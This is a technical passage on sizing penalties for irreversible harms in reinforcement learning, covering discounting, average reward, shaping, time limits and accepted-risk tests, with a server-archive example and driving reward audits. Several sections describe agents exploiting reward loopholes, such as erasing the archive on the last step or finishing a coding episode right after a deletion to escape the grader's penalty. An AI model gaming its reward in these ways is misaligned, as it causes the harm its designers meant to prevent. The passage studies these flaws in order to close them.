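| Task reward | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | Any above 0 |
| 1 at the target equilibrium, 0 elsewhere | Any above 0 |
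| 1 whenever the position is within 1 of the target, at any speed | 111 |
| −1 at high speed, plus a cost for using the thruster | 136 |

The third reward is looser than the second, and it also gives reward to a satellite that is passing the target too fast to recover and is therefore already doomed. The fourth never rewards a doomed state, but it lowers the value of some safe states, because a satellite there has to fly fast or burn fuel to save itself. Under both rewards, doomed states have a higher value than some safe ones until the penalty is over a hundred times the size of the ordinary reward.

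The authors conclude from this that, in general, rewards for safe states and costs on doomed states never raise the threshold and may lower it, while rewards on doomed states and costs on safe states can raise it. In the server room, a bonus for free disk space is risky because the agent can collect it between submitting the purge job and losing the files. An hourly running cost can also be risky if losing the archive ends it. Removing such terms is often easier than raising the penalty, so a designer might look for them first.

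They also advise penalizing the first doomed state when one leads to another. Penalizing the agent when it submits the purge job removes the factor γᵀ. A penalty of K = 100 then deters a one-off gain of 40 however long the delay, and an ongoing penalty of 3 that starts after the submission again deters a lasting gain of 2. This only works for points of no return that a program can recognise, such as an accepted purge job in a log. For any other route to the loss, the penalty still comes when the archive disappears, and its size has to allow for the delay.

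### Penalties without discounting

A designer can also avoid the problem by not discounting. For tasks that always end, *ROSARL* gives a bound on a single penalty that does not depend on γ. The penalty must exceed the range of the ordinary reward, multiplied by the longest expected time to the end of the task and divided by a measure of the agent's control. Control is the smallest difference that switching policies makes to the chance of a safe ending. It is 1 when actions are deterministic and approaches 0 as their outcomes become random. In the paper's four-state example, every move has a reward of −1, the unsafe state is one move away and the goal is two moves away, so the penalty must exceed 2. With the same task length and a control of 0.1, the penalty would have to exceed 20.

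If the task never ends, undiscounted totals can be infinite and no longer rank policies. The usual replacement is the *average-reward criterion*, which ranks policies by their long-run reward per step. This is the limit of the total reward over N steps, divided by N, as N goes to infinity.

A one-time penalty has no effect on long-run average reward per step. A penalty of K = 100 lowers the average by 0.1 over a thousand steps and by 0.0001 over a million, and for any finite K the reduction shrinks to 0 in the limit. An ongoing penalty of 3 per step lowers the average by almost 3 over a thousand steps if the harm comes early, and by exactly 3 in the limit even if it comes late.

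If erasing the archive brings a lasting gain of b per step, the agent's average reward rises by b whatever the one-time penalty K is, so the best policy erases it. If the gain is one-off, neither it nor K affects the average, so erasing and keeping the archive score the same. An ongoing penalty of c per step deters erasing for a lasting gain if c is larger than b, and for a one-off gain if c is positive. K affects the average only if new archives keep arriving and the agent keeps erasing them. For example, if it erases one every 50 steps, a penalty of 100 for each lowers its average by 2 per step.

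The criterion is the limit of the pattern in the first table, and Dewanto and Gallagher set out the algebra. For γ close to 1, the discounted value of a policy is approximately

(average reward)/(1 − γ) + bias

The *bias* is a fixed number, the total the policy gains or loses before it settles into its long-run behaviour. The one-time penalty K appears only in the bias, whereas an ongoing penalty c lowers the first term by c/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

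Control theorists have long regarded this insensitivity to early events as a defect. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) argues that policies chosen only for their average are poorly suited to practice because averaging makes short-term costs irrelevant. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026), which deals with uncertain transition probabilities, notes that a policy with the best possible average can still perform arbitrarily badly before it settles to that average.

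The standard fix is to use the bias as a tie-breaker. A *bias-optimal* policy has the best bias among the policies with the best average. Dewanto and Gallagher describe a series of such refinements, due to Veinott. The strictest is *Blackwell optimality*, which requires a policy to be optimal for every γ above some critical value. With a tie-breaker, a one-time penalty again deters one-off gains, provided K is larger than g. It still can't deter a lasting gain, however small, because policies are compared on their averages first. Even if b is only 0.01, a penalty of 100 no longer deters the harm once γ exceeds 0.9999, and a Blackwell-optimal policy must be optimal above that point too.

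Permanent harms also violate the assumption, common in average-reward methods, that a policy's average reward doesn't depend on the starting state. The assumption holds if every policy eventually settles into the same recurring set of states wherever it starts. In the server room, a policy that never erases anything stays forever among the states with the archive or among those without it, depending on where it starts. An algorithm for this task has to allow for more than one recurring set.

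In *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs*, Omidi, Petrik and colleagues (2025) apply an ongoing penalty and use long-run average reward instead of discounting. The agent gets 1 on every step in an acceptable state. After any violation, the model holds the system in the violating state, where the agent gets 0 forever, even if the real system could have recovered. Each run therefore has a long-run average of 1 if it stays safe forever and 0 if it doesn't, whether the violation happens on step 10 or step 10,000. The expected average equals the probability of never violating the constraint, so a score of 0.95 means a 95% chance of permanent safety.

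The permanent zero is essential here. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) concentrates on goals that are unaffected by adding a finite stretch of history at the start, such as visiting some state again and again, because these suit tasks without an end. "Never lose the archive" is a different kind of goal, since a single bad step at the start violates it permanently. Omidi and colleagues make that step change the reward on every later step, so that it affects the average.

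### Discounting only after the harm

*Eventual discounting* keeps a discount factor γ but applies it only on steps the agent spends in a goal state, which removes the effect of delay. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023) devised it in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* for tasks in which the agent must keep returning to that state.

The paper motivates eventual discounting with a choice between two actions. Action A always leads to a loop that visits the goal every second step. Action B leads with probability α to a loop that visits the goal every step, and otherwise to a dead end. With α = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, ordinary discounting gives A a value of about 50 and B a value of 90, so the agent accepts a 10% chance of permanent failure for more frequent visits. The paper says that no ordinary γ prevents this, although by its own formula B wins only when γ exceeds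 1/α − 1. For α = 0.9 that threshold is 0.11, far below anything designers use. Under eventual discounting, A has a value of 100 and B a value of 90, so the agent chooses A.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) applies the idea to harms. The agent receives a penalty of 1 on the step that enters a harmed state and on every step after it, and discounting by γ begins only once the harm has happened. The total penalty is then exactly 1/(1 − γ) for any run that includes the harm, no matter when it happens, and 0 for any other run. A policy's expected penalty is its probability of ever causing the harm multiplied by that constant, so minimizing the expected penalty minimizes the probability. This match is exact for a permanent harm but only approximate for goals, because a run that ends in failure may visit the goal a few times first.

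In the purge example, if γ = 0.9 and the harmful transition comes fifty steps after the decision, an ordinary discounted penalty of this form would count as about 0.05, compared with 10 under eventual discounting.

Discounting that starts only when harm occurs can't replace the discounting in an ordinary reward, because an agent that earns 1 per step and never causes harm would have an infinite return. Goodall and Belardinelli avoid this by training two policies. One maximizes the task reward with ordinary discounting, and the other minimizes the eventually discounted cost. The second policy takes over whenever the first selects an action that carries too much risk.

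Eventual discounting and the average-reward criterion are also suitable only if the designer wants the penalty not to depend on when the harm happens. Under both, a policy that is certain to lose the archive tomorrow scores the same as one certain to lose it in ten years. If people will be using the archive in the meantime, those ten years are worth something, and an ordinary ongoing penalty gives the agent credit for them.

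## Finite horizons, time limits and episodes that end at the harm

The conversion formula and most of the thresholds so far assume that the task never ends. If the task stops after N steps, an ongoing penalty for a late harm applies for only a few steps, while a one-time penalty stays the same size.

### Harm near the last step

Suppose an episode has N = 100 steps, numbered 0 to 99, with no discounting. The agent can erase the archive once, on any step, for a one-off gain of g = 10. The penalty is either c = 1 on every later step or K = 50 once.

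| Step of the erasure | Later charges | Gain minus ongoing cost | Gain minus one-time penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | −89 | −40 |
| 50 | 49 | −39 | −40 |
| 89 | 10 | 0 | −40 |
| 90 | 9 | 1 | −40 |
| 99 | 0 | 10 | −40 |

Under the ongoing penalty, erasing the archive on any step from 90 to 99 increases the return, because fewer than ten penalties remain. The gain is largest on step 99, so the best policy is to protect the archive for 99 steps and erase it on the last one. A higher c reduces the number of steps on which erasing is worthwhile. With c = 5, only steps 98 and 99 remain, but no value of c deters erasing on step 99. Discounting makes erasing worthwhile earlier. At γ = 0.99, the ten penalties after an erasure on step 89 total only about 9.5, so erasing on that step also increases the return.

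*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a game with the same structure, called the Last Moment problem. The agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0 or jump into a trap for a reward of 1. The trap has no exit and gives −1 on every later step. An agent that knows how much time remains learns to wait until the last step and then jump. This is the intended solution to the game, but a designer trying to prevent a permanent harm would consider the same behavior a failure.

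Hiding the clock may not stop an agent from erasing the archive. An agent that can't tell one step from another has no reason to erase it, since an erasure on a random step leads to an average of about 50 charges for a gain of 10. But Pardo and colleagues note that other observations can reveal the time, such as the distance a robot has travelled, and an agent on a server can read timestamps. Hiding the clock also makes learning less stable, because the same state has different values early and late in the run and the learner averages them.

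The pattern reverses when the gain is lasting. If erasing brings b = 1 on every later step, any per-step penalty c above 1 outweighs the gain whenever steps remain. A one-time penalty of K = 50 instead fails for early erasures, on steps 0 to 48, because more than 50 steps of gain remain.

### Converting the ongoing cost when time is limited

An exact conversion is still possible, but the potential must depend on time. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that a potential can vary over time without changing the best policy. The shaping term is then γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t).

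Without discounting, a harmed state at the start of step t has N − t charges ahead of it, so its potential should be −c(N − t). Intact states have a potential of 0. If the harm occurs on step t:

- the shaping term on that step is −c(N − 1 − t);
- on every later step it is +c, which cancels the ongoing cost;
- after the last step the potential is −c(N − N) = 0, so nothing is left over.

In an episode of N steps, an ongoing cost of c on every step after an erasure on step t is equivalent to a one-time penalty of c(N − 1 − t). With N = 100 and c = 1, the penalty is 99 for an erasure on step 0, 9 on step 90 and 0 on step 99. With discounting, it is γc(1 − γᴺ⁻¹⁻ᵗ)/(1 − γ), which at γ = 0.99 is about 62, 8.6 and 0 for the same three steps. In an endless task with the same cost and discount, the penalty is 99 whenever the erasure happens.

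Devlin and Kudenko also showed that starting estimates can reproduce the effect of a fixed potential but not a changing one. Bahrpeyma points out that if a potential depends only on the state and the time, including the time in the state makes it an ordinary fixed potential. The learner's table then needs a separate entry for each state at each time.

Because this conversion keeps the two rewards equivalent, it also keeps the incentive to wait until step 99. Removing that incentive requires changing the task itself, such as by adding a *closing charge*. After the agent's last action, the training software checks whether the archive exists and subtracts a further amount from the reward if it doesn't. The check has to come after the last action, or it will miss an erasure on step 99.

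With discounting, the right closing charge is γc/(1 − γ), the discounted sum of all the penalties that would have followed the last step. For γ = 0.99 and c = 1, it is 99. After an erasure on step 90, the nine ordinary charges are worth 8.6 and the closing charge is worth 90.4, both discounted to step 90. The total is 99, as it is for an erasure on any other step, so the closing charge restores the constant penalty of the endless task.

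Without discounting, the later costs have no finite total. To keep the total penalty at K, the closing charge must be K − c(N − 1 − t), so the software has to record when the harm occurred. A one-time penalty has the same effect with less code. If the designer wants to keep the ongoing cost and only needs to deter a one-off gain of 10, a fixed closing charge of 11 is enough, because the agent then loses at least 1 no matter when it erases the archive.

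### The potential in the final state

When a run stops after N steps, shaping changes its return by γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), as in the earlier proof. Grześ (2017) pointed out in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that the agent's actions help determine the final state s_N, so the first term can change the best policy. In one of his examples, an agent chooses between an exit with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000 and another with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first exit gives 1000γ and the second gives 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the worse exit whenever γ is above about 0.10.

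Grześ had previously suggested setting the final shaping *term* to zero, but that fails because the same difference in potential can occur one state earlier. He instead applies the rule mentioned above, setting the *potential* of the final state to zero, and does so at fixed step limits too. The same state can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, describe this as a time-dependent potential that drops to zero at the end of the episode, whatever its length.

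Some researchers leave the final potential in place. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for how long a run must be for the leftover term not to change the best policy. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, potentials between 0 and 100, and a best policy that beats the runner-up by 1, the formula requires about 530 steps. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) keeps the term deliberately, because it shows the learner how promising the end of an unsuccessful run was. A second learner then trains on the same experience without shaping, so the distortion doesn't reach the final policy.

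For a permanent harm, the leftover term is the closing charge. The fixed potential that converts c = 1 into K = 99 at γ = 0.99 is −100 in every harmed state. If the software leaves it at −100 after the last step, the penalty for an erasure on step 90 is 99. If the software sets the final potential to zero, the agent gets 99 back on the last step. Discounted to step 90, that is worth 90.4, so the net penalty falls to 8.6, the value of the nine charges. Setting the final potential to zero, as Grześ's rule requires, therefore preserves the original reward, including the incentive to erase the archive late. A designer who wants the penalty of the endless task should leave the final potential at −100.

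### How an end correction can delete the penalty

Without discounting, a one-time penalty is a shaping term. If every harmed state has a potential of −K and every other state has a potential of 0, the change in potential is −K on the step when the harm occurs and 0 on every other step, which is the same as the one-time penalty. A harmed run ends with a potential of −K, which is the total amount the penalty adds to its return.

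Suppose a designer enters the penalty this way in software that automatically zeroes the final potential. With K = 50 and an erasure on step 30, the added rewards are:

| Final potential | Step 30 | Steps 31–98 | Step 99 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left at −50 | −50 | 0 | 0 | −50 |
| Set to 0 | −50 | 0 | +50 | 0 |

The correction cancels the penalty, so erasing for a gain of 10 is worthwhile again. Grześ describes the general case: when potentials decline over a run, setting the final potential to zero "neutralises" the negative shaping rewards. This is desirable when shaping rewards are meant to guide learning without changing the task, but the penalty is meant to change the task.

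The error is easy to miss because −50 still appears in the log at the step of the erasure. Comparing the totals of a scripted run with and without the penalty would expose it. If the run erases the archive and continues to the end, the total should be 50 lower with the penalty. The designer can avoid the error by putting K in the task reward and applying the end correction only to terms meant as hints.

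### Episodes that end at the harm

If the episode ends as soon as the archive disappears, the ongoing penalty never accrues, so the designer has to apply its whole value on the step of the harm. That value is γc/(1 − γ) in an endless task and c(N − 1 − t) in an undiscounted task of N steps. The potential from the ledger can't provide this penalty if the software sets final potentials to zero, because the harmed state is now the final state and the shaping term on the step of the harm is 0 − 0 = 0.

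Even the full value of the ongoing cost may be too small, because ending the episode also ends the ordinary rewards. Suppose each ordinary step costs the agent 1, perhaps to encourage speed, and 200 steps remain after the current one. An ongoing cost of c = 0.5 over those steps comes to 100, so the designer sets a terminal penalty of 100. The agent's options are now:

- keep the archive and lose 200 over the remaining steps;
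- erase it and lose 100.

The agent now loses less by causing the harm and ending the episode than by continuing. If the episode had continued after the erasure, the agent would have lost 1.5 per step, or 300 in total, so a terminal penalty of 300 would match the ongoing penalty. A penalty just above 200 is enough to deter erasing if it brings no other gain. Unlike the end-of-horizon effect, this failure is worst early in the episode, and a penalty of 100 is enough once fewer than 100 steps remain.

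In general, the matching penalty is the discounted sum, over the steps after the harm, of c minus the ordinary reward the agent would have received. With γ = 0.99 and c = 2, it is 99 if the ordinary reward is 1 per step and 297 if it is −1. In the first case, the loss of future rewards provides the rest of the deterrent.

Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy in endless tasks, but Müller and Kudenko note that it can when episodes end. The penalty needed to deter a harm therefore depends on that constant. If ordinary steps earn 0, a terminal penalty of 100 deters an agent from causing the harm for a gain of 10. If an engineer later subtracts 1 from every step's reward to make the agent faster, the agent may have an incentive to cause the harm despite the same penalty, because ending the episode avoids the remaining deductions.

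### How large a terminal penalty has to be

A textbook example by Russell and Norvig, described in *Grid-world ad Russell*, shows the same reversal with uncertain outcomes. An agent moves around a small grid until it reaches an exit worth +1 or one worth −1. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise at right angles to it. In the standard layout, one square is next to the −1 exit and two moves from the +1 exit.

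If moves always worked, an agent on that square would prefer the bad exit once each step cost more than 2. Solving the grid with unreliable moves and no discounting gives a lower threshold, about 1.65, because the longer route then takes more than two moves on average. The penalty is fixed at −1, and whether it deters the agent depends only on the cost of ordinary steps.

*ROSARL*'s bound on a single penalty (reward range × longest expected time to the end ÷ control) covers this kind of task. It depends on several assumptions:

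- there is no discounting, and both the goals and the unsafe states are absorbing;
- a policy that might never finish has a return with no lower limit, so the best policy always finishes;
- the agent's choices affect the chance of a safe ending.

A policy counts as "safe" if it makes the probability of harm as low as possible, which may still be well above zero.

The bound gives the right threshold for the 200-step example only if the reward range includes the 0 that the agent receives after the episode ends. The range is then 1. With 201 steps, counting the current one, and full control, the reward on the step of the harm must be below −201. That reward already includes the ordinary −1 for the step, so K must exceed 200. A designer who considered only the ordinary steps, where the reward is always −1, would calculate a range of zero and conclude that almost any penalty was enough.

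The measure of control is the smallest difference in safety between any two policies. In the server room, two policies that clear old logs in different orders are equally safe, so the control would be 0 and the bound infinite. The bound is useful only if the comparison leaves out pairs of equally safe policies.

The bound can be much higher than necessary. In *ROSARL*'s four-state example, one action aims for the unsafe state and the other for a longer route to the goal. Suppose each move fails 40% of the time. In the first state, a failure sends the agent the other way, and on the longer route it leaves the agent in place. The longer route then takes 1 + 1/0.6 ≈ 2.67 moves on average, and the agent loses 1 per move. Either action can lead to the unsafe state or the longer route, so the agent chooses the safer action as soon as the penalty exceeds 2.67. The bound is 10, based on a range of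 1, a longest expected time of 2 and a control of 0.2. *ROSARL*'s theorem also includes the claim that any smaller penalty makes the best policy unsafe, but a penalty of 5 is a counterexample here, so the bound is better read as a sufficient penalty than as the minimum.

### Time limits that aren't part of the task

Training runs often stop at a time limit even though the real task would continue. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for training environments, distinguishes *termination* from *truncation*. Termination depends on the state the agent has reached and means that no further reward is available. Truncation means only that time ran out. If a race terminates after a set number of laps, the agent should plan for exactly that many, but if the race is truncated, the agent should drive as if it would go on.

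The difference enters the learning algorithm through *bootstrapping*, which uses the learner's current estimate of the next state's value in place of rewards it hasn't yet seen. The target for a step that leads to state s′ is:

- the reward alone, if the episode terminated;
- the reward plus γ times the estimated value of s′, if the episode continued or was truncated.

Pardo and colleagues call it a common mistake to treat a time limit as a true ending, with no value beyond it. For an ongoing cost, this omits every charge after the cutoff. Suppose the servers run indefinitely, but the designer trains in runs of 100 steps with γ = 0.99 and c = 1. After an erasure on step 90, the nine charges within the run total 8.6 after discounting, less than a gain of 10. If the software treats the limit as truncation and has learned that a harmed state is worth −100, bootstrapping adds another 90.4 in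 discounted cost, which brings the total to the full 99. This has the same effect as adding a closing charge for the remaining cost, but doesn't change the reward.

An agent that can't observe how much time is left averages its value estimate for a harmed state over steps that end the run and steps that don't. If one update in a hundred from harmed states comes at the time limit and the software treats it as termination, the estimate settles at about −50 instead of −100. The agent then underestimates the harm by half at every step, not only near the end.

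Mistaking truncation for termination can also make a one-time penalty look stronger than it is. With a lasting gain of b = 1, an erasure on step 50 yields about 38 within the run but 99 in the endless task. A penalty of K = 50 therefore deters that erasure in training but is too small to deter it in the endless task the agent will face.

Pardo and colleagues tested both treatments on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. When the robot could observe the time remaining in a 300-step run, it learned to throw itself forward just before the limit, which gained distance but would have made it fall if the simulation had continued. With bootstrapping at the limit, a robot trained on runs of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. The first policy is correct if the task itself ends at the limit. The archive will still be needed after the training run stops, so its time limit should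 count as truncation.

Bootstrapping only works if the estimates are reliable. An agent that rarely erases the archive sees few harmed states, so its estimates for those states may stay near their starting value of 0 and add almost nothing at the cutoff. Pardo and colleagues recommend varied starting states when short runs leave parts of the task unexplored. Here, that would mean starting some runs with the archive already missing.

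They also say that bootstrapping is valid for any early stop that isn't part of the real task, which would include a run that the designer stops at the harm to save computing time. But if every run stops there, the learner never sees what follows, so it has no data for estimating the value of a harmed state. In that case the designer should apply the whole penalty directly.

### One score for the whole episode

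Developers often train language-model agents, such as coding agents, on a single undiscounted score for the finished episode, so there are no later rewards from which to subtract an ongoing penalty. The grader could read the log and subtract c for every action after the deletion, but this reproduces the end-of-horizon effect. With 50 actions allowed and c = 0.1, the penalty for a deletion on the tenth action is 4 if the agent uses all 50, and a deletion on the last action has no penalty. An agent that decides when to finish can therefore avoid the penalty by finishing right after the deletion.

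The alternative is to decide in advance how long the loss should count. If it should count for 1,000 actions at c = 0.1 per action, the grader subtracts 100 if the archive is missing at the end, regardless of when the agent deleted it. This turns the ongoing penalty into a one-time penalty, which differs from one applied at the moment of deletion only if something restores the archive before the grader checks.

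Some training methods spread the final score over the individual tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time. Bahrpeyma classes this as redistribution because the total for the episode stays the same. Redistribution can place the penalty closer to the command that deleted the archive, but it can't penalize an early deletion more than a late one unless the final score already does.

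## Checking how much risk the penalty accepts

The bounds above give penalties large enough to rule out the harm when each action's outcome is certain. But many actions carry only a chance of harm. A maintenance job might succeed 99 times in 100 and destroy the archive the other time. With any finite penalty, the agent will accept some probability of harm in return for a given gain, and the designer can calculate that probability before training starts.

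### The indifference test

The test compares a gamble with doing nothing. It uses three returns: G₁ if the action succeeds, G₀ if the agent does nothing, and G₂ if the action causes the harm. If q is the probability of harm, acting and doing nothing are equally good when

(1 − q)G₁ + qG₂ = G₀, so q = (G₁ − G₀) / (G₁ − G₂)

This value of q is the *indifference point*. If success is worth 10, inaction 0 and harm −990, it is 10/1,000, or 1%. At a risk of 0.5%, acting has an expected return of 5, so the agent acts. At 2%, the expected return is −10, so it does nothing. (Knox and colleagues, who apply this test to driving, write it with the probability of success, which here is 0.99.)

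The harm return has to include everything the agent receives when the harm occurs. In the example, a failed job brings no gain. If the job still freed disk space when it destroyed the archive, the harm return would be 10 − 990 = −980 and the accepted risk would be 10/990, still about 1%. The difference is larger for small penalties. With K = 20, the accepted risk is 33% if the agent loses the gain when the job fails and 50% if it keeps the gain.

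A designer can also start from a tolerable risk and solve for the penalty K. If failure forfeits a gain of 10, a tolerance of 1% requires K = 990, a tolerance of 0.1% requires 9,990, and a tolerance of one in a million requires about 10 million.

The accepted risk applies to each gamble, not to the whole episode. Suppose the agent has 100 jobs to do, each worth 10 and each with a 0.9% risk of destroying the archive. With K = 990, every job is worth doing, and the chance of losing the archive by the end is about 60%. A designer who wants at most a 1% risk per episode needs a much larger penalty.

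### How timing changes the accepted risk

With an ongoing cost, the accepted risk depends on when the agent gambles. Take c = 10 per step, N = 100 steps and no discounting, with success again worth 10:

| Step of the gamble | Charges after a failure | Total cost | Accepted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 990 | 1% |
| 50 | 49 | 490 | 2% |
| 89 | 10 | 100 | 9.1% |
| 98 | 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 99 | 0 | 0 | Anything below 100% |

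A one-time penalty of 990 keeps the accepted risk at 1% on every step. An ongoing cost of c = 10 does the same in an endless task with γ = 0.99, where it converts to K = 990.

Delaying the harm raises the accepted risk because the penalty is discounted more. If the archive disappears fifty steps after the gamble and the gain comes at once, a penalty of 990 is discounted to 599 at γ = 0.99, and the accepted risk is 1.6%. At γ = 0.9, the penalty is discounted to 5.1, and the accepted risk is 66%.

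A delayed gain has the opposite effect. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox calculates that with ten steps per second and γ = 0.99, a reward 23 seconds away keeps a tenth of its value. A car that earns 10 for arriving in 23 seconds and loses 990 for crashing now would accept a crash risk of about 0.1%, instead of the 1% it would accept without discounting. Knox advises keeping the discount factor that defines the task separate from the one the learning algorithm uses. A designer should run the test with both, because the algorithm's discount factor determines what the agent learns to do.

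The training software may also alter the reward, for example by *clipping* it, which limits every reward to a fixed range. In Knox's example, a collision gives a reward of −1,000,000 and reaching the destination gives +1, so the accepted risk of a collision is about one in a million. If the software clips rewards to between −1 and 1, this risk rises to 50%.

### What the test found in driving research

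Knox and colleagues applied the test to reward functions for autonomous driving. They collected 19 publications, made up of all those they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues when their survey began and some from respected autonomous-driving venues. They arbitrarily picked ten to examine closely, mostly by writing to the researchers for missing details. Nine of the ten, published between 2017 and 2020, gave enough information to calculate returns.

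"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" first compares two drives without any gamble. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions give the crash a higher return. Knox's slides give an example in which a car earns +1 for each of four stretches of progress and −1 for the crash that follows, so the drive scores 3 and staying parked scores 0. The indifference test can't give a useful result for such a reward, because even a certain crash scores higher than staying parked.

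For the other two, the researchers converted the indifference point into distance per crash. With p as the probability of success, the distance is

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × the length of a successful trip

The first term is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 is the half-trip that ends in the crash. At p = 0.99 the result is 99.5 trip lengths. One of the two rewards, by Isele and colleagues (2018), gave +1 for crossing an intersection with a blocked view, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per step. Without the per-step penalty, the accepted risk is 1/11, or about 9%, which is one crash per 10.5 crossings.

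Under all nine rewards, a car that crashed as often as a drunk American 16- or 17-year-old would score higher than a parked one. Even under the most cautious reward, driving would still score higher at 2,000 times that crash rate. Two caveats apply, though neither comes close to explaining a factor of 2,000. The benchmark is rough, because the researchers took the rate of police-reported collisions for that age group and multiplied it by 37 to allow for alcohol. One of the nine rewards also came from a racing game, which they say should not be judged by road-safety standards.

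### The objection that the car will learn not to move

A large collision penalty can stop a car from learning to drive. Early in training the car crashes often, so it may settle on staying parked and never gather the experience it needs to improve. With the returns used above, a car that crashes on 5% of trips has an expected return of −40, so staying parked is better for that car. At a crash rate of 0.5%, the expected return is +5.

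Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but deny that it justifies a lenient reward. A penalty small enough to get a bad driver moving is too small for a good one, so it would have to change as the car improved. They argue that the reward should define the task, including the risk that people would tolerate on a real road. The designer can then deal with the learning problem separately, by starting from a competent policy or by raising the penalty gradually to its true value.

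Their reply is persuasive about what the final penalty should be, but it leaves open whether training will succeed at that penalty, which is a question about the learning method.

### Later rewards and later tests

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) later surveyed driving rewards in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* and found no framework for validating them except the manual checks by Knox and colleagues. They consider those checks hard to carry out in a domain as complex as driving, and give the example of searching for undesired behaviour that a reward encourages by accident. That search is much more open-ended than the indifference test. They also observe that a hand-set collision penalty is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of the other rewards. The indifference point expresses that dependence as a single probability.

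Some recent rewards still have very high indifference points. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 for reaching the goal and −50 for a collision. Wang and colleagues used the same two numbers in 2020, in one of the seven rewards that ranked the crash above staying parked. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), in which simulated cars learn by driving among each other, gives 1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for each collision.

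| Reward | Goal | Crash | Accepted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ethics-Aware*, vehicle | 25 | −10 | 71% |
| *Ethics-Aware*, pedestrian or cyclist | 25 | −15 | 63% |
| *Risk-Aware* | 100 | −50 | 67% |
| *Building reliable sim driving agents* | 1 | −0.75 | 57% |

These figures assume that a crash prevents the car from reaching its goal and that a parked car earns 0. They are rough for the first two papers, whose rewards also include terms on every step. They also cover only the reward, so an agent may drive more safely if its training includes another safeguard. In the self-play simulator, cars can continue after a crash, and a car that collides once and then reaches its goal earns 0.25. Even if a crash is certain, that is more than the car would earn by staying parked.

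Designers can also accept a high risk deliberately. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) draws each agent's collision weight at random between 0 and 1 to fill the simulator with varied drivers. The penalty for a crash at 10 metres per second is twice the weight, and each waypoint earns 0.25. An agent with a weight of 0.1 loses 0.2 in such a crash, which is less than it gains at one waypoint. For weights of 0.5 or more, a crash also ends the drive, so the agent loses the rewards for all its remaining waypoints.

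*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) turns the comparison of gambles into a score called the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. The score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well a person's ranking of several outcomes or gambles agrees with the reward function's ranking by expected return. In the paper's driving example, success is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash is worth 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Someone who would rather stay parked disagrees with the reward function on one of the six pairs these four options form and agrees on the other five, which gives a score of (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

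In endless tasks, potential-based shaping does not change the score if all the gambles share the same starting conditions, so a matched K and c get the same score. But the score weights every pair equally, so a reward that misranks only the dangerous gamble can still score well if the list is long. A designer concerned about a permanent harm should therefore look at which pairs disagree.

In a study, 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners picked rewards that trained good policies 41% more often when they had access to the score. Access also cut their reported mental workload by a factor of 1.5. The task was to find food and water in a small simulated world, so the study supports the method as a general aid to choosing rewards but provides little evidence about rare, permanent harms.

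In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) use comparisons to set the weights in the first place. They make up pairs of outcomes and ask a person which one they prefer. For the archive, the choice might be between finishing 500 jobs but losing the archive, and finishing no jobs but keeping it. If each job is worth 10 and the person chooses to keep the archive, K must be above 5,000. Each answer cuts the remaining range roughly in half, so ten answers narrow a range of 10,000 to about 10. However, one mistaken answer can permanently exclude the right value.

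### Limiting the harm instead of pricing it

Even with a carefully chosen penalty, the designer doesn't know how often the trained agent will cause the harm. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, raise this as a drawback of large negative rewards. They also consider it inappropriate to subtract the cost of an explosion from a chemical plant's yield when lives are at stake.

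The alternative is a *constrained Markov decision process*, in which the agent maximizes its reward while keeping the expected total of a separate cost below a limit. The meaning of that limit depends on whether a harm counts toward the total once or on every step.

Geibel and Wysotzki apply a single penalty of 1 when a run ends in an error state, and they don't discount it. The total is 1 in a run with the harm and 0 in any other run, so the expected total is exactly the probability of harm. A limit of 0.01 on the expected total means that at most 1% of runs may lose the archive, whenever the loss happens.

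If the cost is 1 on every step after the harm, the expected total is the average number of steps spent without the archive. In a run of 100 steps, a limit of 0.99 on this total allows a 1% chance of losing the archive on step 0 or a 9.9% chance of losing it on step 89, while a loss on step 99 adds nothing to the total. This limit is sensible if the damage is proportional to the time without the archive, but not if the loss matters equally whenever it occurs.

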